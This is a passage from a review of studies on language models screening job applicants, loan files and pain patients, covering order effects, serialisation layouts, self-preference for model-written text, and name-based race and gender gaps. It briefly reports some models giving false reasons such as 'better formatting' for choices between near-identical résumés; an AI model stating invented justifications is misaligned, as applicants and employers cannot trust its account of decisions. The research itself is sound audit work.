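| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 | 99 | under 1 | 95 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70 | 93 | 1 | 90 |

Eight of the nine models almost never picked the worse candidate. Their usual mistake was declining to choose between unequal candidates. Llama 3.3 70B treated equal candidates correctly 96% of the time, but partly because it declined to choose so often. It also declined in about half the pairs where one candidate had an extra qualification. Equal and unequal pairs therefore need to be tested together.

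Signs of race or gender made the models less likely to treat equal candidates as equal, and most then declined to choose in fewer than 90% of the equal pairs. Some gave false reasons for their choice, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés looked much alike.

Castleman and colleagues shuffled the order without measuring its effect, but their error rates limit how large it can have been. Suppose that a model gives the right answer for a pair in one order and a wrong one in the other. With random order, it gets that pair wrong half the time. If s is the share of pairs whose outcome depends on order and e is the error rate, then

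e ≥ s/2, so s ≤ 2e

GPT-5 got 13.5% of the pairs wrong when the candidates were one qualification apart, so order can have changed the outcome in at most 27% of those pairs. When the candidates were three qualifications apart, the limit was 3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the same limits were 91% and 17%. The true figures could be far lower. Even these limits show that order can rarely change a capable model's choice once one candidate is clearly better.

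But they apply only if the model may decline to choose. An employer who needs a ranked list has to force a choice, and order is most likely to determine that choice in pairs where the model would have declined. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many applicants for competitive jobs differ by about one qualification, which would make such pairs common.

Real résumés are also messier than generated ones. When the researchers edited anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum in the same way, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average and wrongly declined to choose 10 points more often. The type of qualification mattered less, with models picking the better candidate 85% of the time when the difference was an educational credential and 81% when it was a soft skill such as curiosity.

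### Scores that don't separate candidates

Scoring each file separately removes the order of the files from the prompt, but it helps only if the scores reflect how well each candidate fits the job. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested this on 13 variants from the free versions of eight chatbot services. He wrote one résumé for a finance director's job, one for a human-resources manager's job and one for a senior post in fraud prevention. The chatbots scored each résumé from 1 to 100 for all three jobs, so the résumé matched the job in three of the nine combinations.

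Webster then calculated how much of the variation in each chatbot's scores came from whether the résumé matched the job. The share ranged from 79% for the standard version of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to zero for Grok 3. For the human-resources job, ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83 and the other two 61 and 24. Grok gave the matching résumé 92, the fraud résumé 92 and the finance résumé 89.

A second test used two résumés from service workers, neither qualified to be a finance director. One was well written and contained no finance experience. The other was full of finance terms used absurdly, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok scored the first 15 and the second 92. The "thinking" version of Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, gave them 10 and 89.5. ChatGPT and the faster version of Gemini scored both low.

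Grok could therefore reject an irrelevant résumé, but the right vocabulary was enough to change its decision. A finance manager's résumé probably shares much of its business vocabulary with a human-resources manager's, which may be why Grok failed to distinguish them in the first test.

Webster tested each chatbot on only three jobs and a handful of résumés, so the evidence about any one of them is thin, and he used versions that were current in mid-2025. He disclosed that he later worked as a contractor for Microsoft, which owns one of the services he tested. Still, his tests were easy, and a tool that fails them can't be relied on to rank applicants.

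Order can also affect the results when scores don't distinguish between applicants. If two applicants both get 92, the software has to list one first, and many sorting programs leave tied entries in the order they arrived. A recruiter who reads only the top of the list would then see some applicants because they applied earlier, even though the model had shown no order effect.

### Forty hires in a row

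Besides position in a list, the order of events can matter when a model makes a series of decisions and receives the results. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a game that psychologists had already tried on people.

The model acts as a hiring consultant in an invented town whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds it is given a vacancy and picks one of four applicants, one from each group, with no other information about them. It is then told whether the hire succeeded and earns a point if so. The 20 possible jobs fall into four classes, represented by lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

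Any way of choosing therefore earns 36 points on average, and the group makes no difference. But if a model picks a Tufa for the first doctor's post, the hire will probably succeed, and that success counts in favor of picking a Tufa for the next one. If the first hire fails, the model may try an Aima instead and keep picking Aimas from then on. Chance in the first few rounds can determine which group gets which jobs, because the model never tries the other groups often enough to gather evidence that they would do just as well.

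To measure how far the groups ended up in separate jobs, Wu and colleagues calculated a stratification index. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires in the four classes of job, the group's entropy, a measure of how evenly its hires are spread, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups. It is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the classes and 2 if each group works in only one class. Random hiring gives about 0.25 instead of 0 because small numbers of hires are rarely spread evenly.

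People who played the game scored 0.84, equivalent to a group having 70% of its hires in one class, 20% in a second and 10% in a third. The leading models averaged 1.39, equivalent to 85% in one class and 15% in another. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.79 when it answered without explaining its reasoning. Within each family of models, the newer and larger ones separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, although newer models generally do better on standard bias tests that ask isolated questions.

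Most of the models' preferences arose within each game. Each model played 30 times, with the jobs in a different order each time. If it always gave the Tufa the doctors' posts, the cause would have to be something fixed, such as the sound of the name. Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs differed between games, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and found an average of 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people.

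Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. Without written reasoning it scored only 0.30, compared with 0.48 for o3, so it repeated much of the same pattern from game to game. The prompt listed the groups in the same order every round, so list order may have contributed to this pattern, and the names may have too. Claude Sonnet 4's index of 1.79 is therefore weaker evidence of preferences learned from feedback than o3's similar index.

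Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference to three of the four models, and asking for written reasoning helped only slightly. Cutting every applicant's chance of success to 10% helped more, since frequent failures gave the models a reason to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index was still 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o's index fell to the level of random choice, but rose again to 0.82 when Wu and colleagues then gave each job its own success rate, from 6% to 87%.

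Changing the goal worked best. Wu and colleagues offered the models a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that class of job. The first such hire earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Every model except Gemini then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would. This is not very surprising, because the bonus directly rewarded an even spread and every applicant was equally likely to succeed. If some applicants were better suited to a job, the same bonus could lead a model to pass them over. Asking the models to be fair also helped some of them, but much less.

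In ordinary résumé screening, unlike in this game, the model usually starts each call with no memory of earlier candidates, and employers don't find out within seconds whether a hire has worked out. The result is more relevant to systems that record their decisions and the outcomes and consult that record before the next decision.

Real files also contain more than a group label. One variant was about resettling refugees, with groups named after very small peoples of Siberia and the Caucasus. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70. Adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42, though neither has any obvious bearing on where someone would settle well. With age and education included, most models came close to random assignment, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.6.

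## Experiments that change how a file is laid out or written

Moving a file up or down a list leaves the file itself unchanged. Other experiments keep the facts about a candidate the same and change the text that presents them. Loan files are the simplest case, because the borrower has no say in that text. A bank stores each borrower as a row in a table, but a language model reads text, so software has to turn the row into text first. This step is known as serialisation. The same invented borrower could reach the model in any of these layouts:

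| Layout | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| JSON | {age: 45, sex: male, loan duration: 36 months, purpose: car repair} |
| GReaT | age is 45, sex is male, loan duration is 36 months, purpose is car repair |
| LIFT | A 45-year-old man is applying for a 36-month loan for car repair. |

JSON is a general-purpose data format. GReaT and LIFT come from earlier research on using language models with tables.

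### Loan files in seven layouts

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested whether layout matters, using three public datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States with between 614 and 1,451 loan applications each. Besides the three layouts above, they tried a bulleted list, short sentences ("The age is 45."), the HTML code of web pages and the typesetting code LaTeX.

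The researchers tested ten models on the applications: eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, and two versions of FinMA, a model trained for financial tasks. They asked each model whether the applicant was likely to repay. To avoid random sampling, they used whichever of the two permitted answers the model assigned the higher probability. They averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt.

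They measured accuracy with the F1 score. For an answer such as "will repay", F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's "will repay" answers that were correct and R is the share of actual repayers for whom the model answered "will repay". The final score averages the two answers' F1 scores, giving more weight to the more common answer.

The best layout depended on the model and the country. Gemma 2 9B with GReaT and Llama 3 70B with LIFT scored highest on the Ghanaian files. The two finance models scored highest on the German files, with the list and the short sentences. Gemma 2 27B did best on the US files in every layout except LIFT. Text that read more naturally didn't consistently improve scores.

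With JSON, none of the models beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and most did no better than a rule that gives every applicant the same answer. A few combinations of model and layout did slightly better than logistic regression. Adding two to eight solved examples to the prompt raised F1 by 4.9% to 59.6%, and the differences between layouts were then modest.

The files stated each applicant's sex, so Azime and colleagues could compare men's and women's approval rates. They also calculated an equal-opportunity gap, which counts only the applicants who deserved a loan:

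gap = P(approved | creditworthy man) − P(approved | creditworthy woman)

The most accurate layouts weren't consistently the fairest. The paper's abstract describes GReaT and LIFT as more accurate but less fair. The detailed results are more mixed, because the gaps also varied with the model and the country. For example, instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) made Gemma 2 fairer on the US files in some layouts and less fair in others.

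Any trade-off between accuracy and fairness here comes partly from how the gap is calculated. A model that approves everyone or refuses everyone has a gap of zero between men and women, and many of the models came close to doing this. If a better layout leads such a model to distinguish between applicants, its accuracy can rise, but a gap can also appear.

The gaps are also hard to tell from chance. Each test used a fifth of a dataset, or about 120 to 290 applications, and most applicants were men. If a test set had 40 creditworthy women, refusing four more of them would change the gap by 10 points. Random guesses, which do not depend on sex, produced gaps of 38 points on the German files and 35 on the US files, while the largest gap for any language model with JSON was 17.

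The Ghanaian files include the ratio of the amount granted to the amount requested, and the "correct" answer was whether the bank had granted the request, so a layout could score well just by making that ratio easier to read. LIFT also corrected misspelled field names, so it changed more than the layout. On the US files, the loan's identification number seemed to influence most decisions, although the researchers call this part of their analysis inconclusive.

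### Résumés with the same facts

A language model may not receive the layout that a job applicant chose for a résumé. Before the model can process a two-column PDF, software has to put the text into a single sequence. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) describes a system that finds the blocks of text on a page and restores their reading order. Software that reads straight across both columns might instead mix a list of skills with a list of past jobs, producing "payroll Office manager Excel 2019–2024".

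Chen and Xiao (2026) included this kind of damage in a controlled test, reported in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. Every candidate had a bulleted résumé and four variants of it: a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with the flaws of a badly converted file. An automatic check for problems such as lost or added facts removed five of the 510 résumés.

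Six small open-weight models scored each résumé separately. The researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same job, then counted how often the result changed when both résumés switched from the original to the same variant.

| Model | Ranks the stronger candidate higher | Result changes with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
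| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

The order of the files can't explain these changes, because the models processed each résumé separately. The changes include ties that became wins as well as swapped winners, and some correct an earlier mistake. The rates are still high. If Llama 3.1 8B had an independent 78.1% chance of ranking the stronger candidate higher with each version, its answer would change in 2 × 0.781 × 0.219, or 34%, of pairs, ignoring ties. That isn't much more than the actual 29.6%.

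For Qwen2.5 7B, the conversion flaws changed 47% of the results, AI polishing 40%, paragraphs 38% and extra words 25%. The same changes affected only 4% to 5% of the results from two older keyword-matching methods, because the rewrites kept most of the key phrases. But these methods ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time.

Larger models may be less sensitive to how a résumé is written. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 usually declined to choose between reworded copies of the same résumé. However, rewording is a milder change than scrambling the text, and these models were allowed to declare a tie.

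None of these experiments used insurance claims, changed the order of the fields in a loan file, or compared the same résumé as a PDF and a Word document.

### Models that judge their own writing

Style can also favour one group of applicants if models prefer the kind of text that group submits. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. The study used 2,245 real résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Nine models each rewrote the short summary at the top of every résumé, based on the rest of the document. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger.

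Both summaries described the same person, but the model's summary could have been better written. The researchers kept it to between 32 and 84 words, the middle half of the range for human summaries. They then used a regression to adjust for measurable features of the text, including word count, tone, use of pronouns and similarity to the rest of the résumé. As a separate check, 18 paid annotators judged samples of the summaries without knowing who had written them.

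| Model | Picks its own summary | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 49% |

Xu and colleagues report the adjusted result for the first six models as a self-preference of 67% to 82%. That figure is the model's lead, the rate at which it picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the human one. For GPT-4o, 91% minus 9% gives 82 points. (In an earlier abstract of the study, the range is 68% to 92%.)

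The adjustment is less certain than the raw result because GPT-4o chose the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs, which gives the regression little information about when it would do so. Comparison with the annotators' choices is a more direct check. The three models in this comparison, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, consistently picked their own summaries even when the annotators preferred the human ones. When the models only polished the human summary, which is probably closer to what many applicants do, the adjusted lead was still 47 to 69 points for the six models at the top of the table.

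However, a model that favours any machine-written summary would also choose its own over a person's, and comparisons between models suggest that this general preference explains most of the effect. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5 points and over GPT-4o's by 12. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 18 points, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference. When the researchers used the annotators' judgements to account for quality, they found no significant self-preference between models. An applicant may therefore gain more from using a language model at all than from using the same one as the employer.

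They also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. The evaluating model had to pick four résumés from a pool of ten, which contained two versions from each of five people, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the model itself. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average, but the résumés with the model's summaries led by 23 to 60 points, depending on the occupation. The lead was largest in sales and accounting.

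The paper describes candidates with model-written résumés as 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. If these figures are differences in shares of the shortlist, that wording understates the effect. A 60-point lead would make model-written résumés four times as likely to be shortlisted as human-written ones (80% of the places against 20%), and a 23-point lead would make them 1.6 times as likely (61.5% against 38.5%). But a real pool doesn't contain two versions of each candidate, and applicants who all use language models have no such advantage over one another.

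### Two attempts to reduce the preference

Xu and colleagues first told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to consider only its quality. The adjusted lead fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3.

They then had each model vote together with Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no preference for their own summaries. The majority vote cut the leads to 30 points for GPT-4o, 23 for Llama 3.3 70B and 29 for DeepSeek-V3.

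This looks better, but random votes would produce much of the same improvement. Suppose that two coin tosses replaced the small models. If the large model picks its own summary with probability p, its choice wins unless both coins go against it, which happens a quarter of the time:

P(own summary wins) = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2

The lead is then p − ½, half of the original 2p − 1. Two random coin flips would therefore cut GPT-4o's lead from 82 points to 41, so a smaller lead doesn't establish that the panel was better at recognising a good summary.

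### Cover letters by newer models

The closest replication on newer models uses cover letters. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the applications one at a time from 1 to 10. The other two were small models that an applicant could run on a laptop.

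When the evaluators saw only the letter, a candidate's score depended on which model had written the letter. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

Self-preference was then the clearer pattern, though small. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own no advantage. For comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by an average of 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

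Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. In one simulation, the 25 candidates with the best CV scores used letters written by one model and the other 25 used letters written by another. In the worst combination, Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the stronger group and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker one, and the stronger group lost about 1.8 more places than when everyone used the same model.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Pagan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation based on measurable features of the letters, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement. These features accounted for almost as much of the variation in scores as knowing which model wrote the letters. Similarity to the advertisement had by far the largest effect when the evaluators saw only the letter.

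Since a model wrote every letter, the experiment can't show whether newer models still prefer machine-written text to human writing. Its effects may also be smaller partly because it used separate scores instead of forced choices.

### Whether layout and style are evidence of merit

An employer could defend some of these effects, because a clear, well-organised résumé may show that an applicant is careful and can write, and many jobs require both. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a screening system for Japanese résumés, grades structure and language as well as content, using criteria from job-hunting guides. A model that scores a résumé higher after a rewrite may be responding to something relevant.

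But the writing in an application is evidence about the applicant only if the applicant did it. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, which found that widespread AI use made written applications much less informative and led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. The model screening applicants must also reward good writing in particular. GPT-4o and the two other models with annotated comparisons did not do this when they chose their own summaries over human ones that readers thought were better.

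The defence fails for text that the applicant never sees. A badly converted résumé may reflect the employer's software more than the candidate, and a borrower doesn't choose between JSON and LIFT. A lender can reasonably pick the layout that gives the most accurate decisions and use it for everyone. But if the same borrower would be approved under one layout and refused under another, nothing about the borrower explains the difference.

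## Experiments that change only the candidate's name

Changing a name alters much less of a file than changing its layout. In the early experiments, changing the name alone could still affect a model's judgement, but the results differed on who benefited.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested retrieval models, which rank resumes by how closely each resume's vector matches the job posting's. The models often ranked candidates with white-associated names above those with Black-associated names.

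Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite tendency in general-purpose models. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They replaced the name, pronouns and any other clues to race or gender, so the experiment changed slightly more than the name. The models read each whole application, summarized it, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

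The eight models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the differences were smaller for the two Mistral models. Gaebler and colleagues then tested variations of the set-up on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

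### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues tested more models and used a simpler task. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged every profile separately, answering "yes" or "no".

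A positive gap in the table means the model output "yes" more often for white names. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of discordant pairs.

| Model | Answers "yes" | Gap, in points | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% |
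| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. It rejected about 10% of the candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names.

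The other 13 models all leaned towards Black names. For seven of them, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models, and the remaining four could easily be zero. (Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of September 2026 found no name effect that survived such a correction.)

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models better behaved first overcorrected an older bias and has since brought some models closer to neutral. That is plausible, but their evidence on older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. They also gave it different tasks, with one asking for a summary and a score based on a full application, and the other for a single word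 based on a short profile. A model's age therefore doesn't determine which group it favours. Size may matter too, since Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap and the much bigger Llama 3.3 70B had almost none.

Gao and colleagues had gender results for 13 of the models, with 48,048 pairs each. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The preference for women in most models matches the direction of Rozado's side-by-side comparisons, which showed a preference for female names.

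Claude 3 Haiku, which produced the 5.80-point gap, accepted only a quarter of the files. That works out to about 22% of men and 28% of women, so men's selection rate was 79% of women's. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags a selection process when this ratio is below 80%. A model with the same gap that accepted 80% of candidates would pass easily.

Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring white names tend to favour men, and take this as a sign that the same training shifted both preferences. But the correlation between the race and gender gaps in their tables is only 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so among the newer models a preference for Black names doesn't predict a preference for women.

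### Changed decisions behind a small gap

In the race test, Llama 3.1 8B said "yes" to only the white-named candidate in 1,460 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in 2,183:

gap = (1,460 − 2,183) / 24,024 = −3.0 points

discordant pairs = (1,460 + 2,183) / 24,024 = 15.2%

The model thus gave different decisions in five times as many pairs as the gap alone would suggest. The contrast is even greater for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave different decisions in 2,803 pairs. Of these, 1,382 favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black name, so the gap was 0.16 points.

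These figures mean more when the model is selective. Every discordant pair contains exactly one "yes", so if D is the share of discordant pairs and y is the overall share of "yes" answers, then

share of accepted files refused under the other name = D / 2y

Of the files GPT-OSS-120B accepted, 45% (0.117 / 0.26) got a "no" when they carried the other name. The figure is 18% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2% for Gemma 4 31B.

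The name may not have decided all these cases. GPT-OSS-120B output "yes" for 13% of the files in the race test and 45% in the gender test, though both tests used the same prompt and the same method to create profiles. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Something other than the names evidently changed between the two runs, and it had a far larger effect than race or gender.

### Telling a name effect from noise

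Suppose a model changes its answer in some share of repeats of the same prompt. Even if names had no effect, the same share of pairs would be discordant, with about half favouring each group. This noise adds discordant pairs without systematically moving the gap in either direction. It can't plausibly explain why Llama 3.1 8B favoured the Black name in 723 more pairs than the white name, but it could explain many of the other 2,920 discordant pairs.

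The only way to find out how much a model's answers vary by chance is to submit the same file under the same name more than once. Gao and colleagues did not do this, because they treated temperature 0 as a guarantee of fixed answers. But Atil and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of models whose settings should have made them deterministic.

A medical audit shows how to measure the noise. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models descriptions of patients in acute pain and asked them to rate the pain and choose a type of painkiller. The patients came from four racial groups and both sexes. In one condition the prompt stated race and sex, and in another it gave only a name, with two names for each combination of race and sex.

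In the first of their two studies, four models assessed six cases five times per name, at a temperature of 0.7. Each repeat had its own seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing its answer. Young and Matthews first counted how often the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed between two seeds when the prompt was identical. They call this rate the noise floor. They then counted how often the decision changed when both the seed and the patient's identity were different:

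| Model | Same name, new seed | New name, new seed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 9.2% |

In the right-hand column, Ministral's decision changed in almost one in five cases when the patient's name was changed. Most of those decisions would have changed even with the same name, so that column alone overstates the name's effect.

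The comparison is fair only if the seeds differ in both columns. When two names shared a seed, the decision changed in only 1.4% to 8.6% of pairs, because the same random choices tended to produce the same answer. Comparing those figures with the noise floor would make it look as if changing the name made the models more consistent.

The second study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2. None of the 1,386 comparisons between a group and white men was significant after correction for the number of tests. Within individual configurations, six differences did remain significant after a correction. All six favoured Black patients and arose when the prompt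 stated the patient's race.

The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings. On the clinician's cases, every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on the 0–10 scale. But the first study had only six cases and could not rule out a difference of 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations.

How the model was run affected its recommendations more than the patient's identity did. When Young and Matthews switched Gemma 3 12B from a compressed copy on their own computer to a less compressed one on a commercial service, the rate at which it recommended the high dose rose by about 24 percentage points. A similar difference might also explain why GPT-OSS-120B had two different acceptance rates, though nothing in the hiring audit confirms this.

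Young and Matthews revised their cases after a failed pilot. The first version included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. An audit can't detect a name effect if the file already contains the answer. A résumé audit would have the same problem if every candidate clearly passed or clearly failed.

### Preferences for particular names

Noise can lead some discordant pairs to favor one group and some the other. The same can happen if a model favors or penalizes individual names for reasons unrelated to the group they suggest.

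Young and Matthews found a possible example in the names for white men, the group they compared all the others with. Gemma 3 12B gave patients called Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67, the lowest of the 16 names. The other 15 averages were between 7.73 and 7.83, including 7.77 for Todd Walsh, the other white man. Ratings for the seven other groups averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

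If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name in the experiment, the model would have appeared to rate every other group's pain higher than white men's. Young and Matthews did not test the differences between names statistically, so Greg Baker's low average may be chance. But using more than one name per group made it possible to ask whether the result was specific to that name.

Yin and colleagues found a clearer preference in their side-by-side résumé comparisons. They had chosen common names of white Americans to avoid racial differences. Even so, Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials, or 64%. The probability of a result this uneven by chance is about 0.002. The main experiment contained 12 pairs of same-gender names. Multiplying by 12, in case this pair was the most uneven, still gives only 0.023.

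Each fictional candidate also had an address and other personal details. To check that these weren't responsible, Yin and colleagues ran further comparisons in which they swapped only the names.

The strength of these preferences varied between models. In comparisons of three candidates, each of the 30 names would have won about 32 times if the model ignored names. GPT-4o-mini chose every name between 24 and 38 times, close to what chance would produce. Claude 3 Haiku's choices were much more uneven, and Llama 3 8B's were in between. However, GPT-4o-mini showed a small but significant name preference when it compared two candidates.

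For an applicant, a consistent bias against their name is worse than random variation in a model's scores. Random variation may lose them one interview and win them the next, but people usually apply for every job under the same name, so the bias can affect every application. An audit that averages over many names can show that a model treats groups equally without detecting a bias against one name.

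### Summaries that leave the name out

A recruiter may see only a model's summary of each résumé, not a score. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether a candidate's name can affect that summary even when the summary omits the name.

Researchers built 1,073 résumés by taking career histories from anonymised data and adding duties from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, then matched them with current job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, drawn from a pool of 320 first names. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma) wrote nearly a million summaries.

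Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to give facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job. The instructions required neutral pronouns, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name.

Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice, so they too could compare the effect of a new name with ordinary variation. They measured the similarity of two summaries by their Jaccard overlap:

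J = number of different words in both summaries / number of different words in either

If two summaries share 60 words and each has 20 that the other lacks, their overlap, J, is 60/100, or 0.6. Nghiem and colleagues calculated the average overlap between summaries for different names and subtracted the average overlap between repeats for the same name. A result below zero means that changing the name altered the wording more than repeating the prompt did.

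It was slightly below zero for all four models. The differences were larger in the third and fourth sentences than in the earlier ones, and larger for the three open models than for GPT-4o-mini. Average length and tone hardly changed. The groups' average lengths differed by at most 0.71 tokens, in summaries of roughly 100 tokens, and their average sentiment scores by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

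The factual content also stayed largely the same. The differences were mainly in the evaluative sentence, and they were concentrated in a minority of cases where the wording changed much more than usual. When Nghiem and colleagues had a language model make simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, some decisions changed too, in both directions and without a consistent disadvantage for any group.

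An audit of average outcomes would miss this, just as one can learn little about GPT-OSS-120B's 2,803 discordant pairs from its gap of 0.16 points. The experiment also matters for employers who hide names from the people making decisions, because if the model sees the name before it writes the summary, removing the name afterwards does not undo any change in wording.

### Even mortgage decisions and uneven internal states

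Loan files usually contain clearer criteria than résumés. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested how Google's Gemma 3 12B judged 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and county. They differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name.

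The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved only the white-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. The gap is therefore 2/1,500, or 0.13 points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it, is approximately the square root of the number of discordant pairs divided by the number of pairs:

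√22 / 1,500 = 0.31 points

The 95% confidence interval is about −0.5 to 0.7 points, which rules out a 2-point gap like the one among employers. Fewer than 3% of approved applications were refused under the other name, according to the formula used for the hiring audit.

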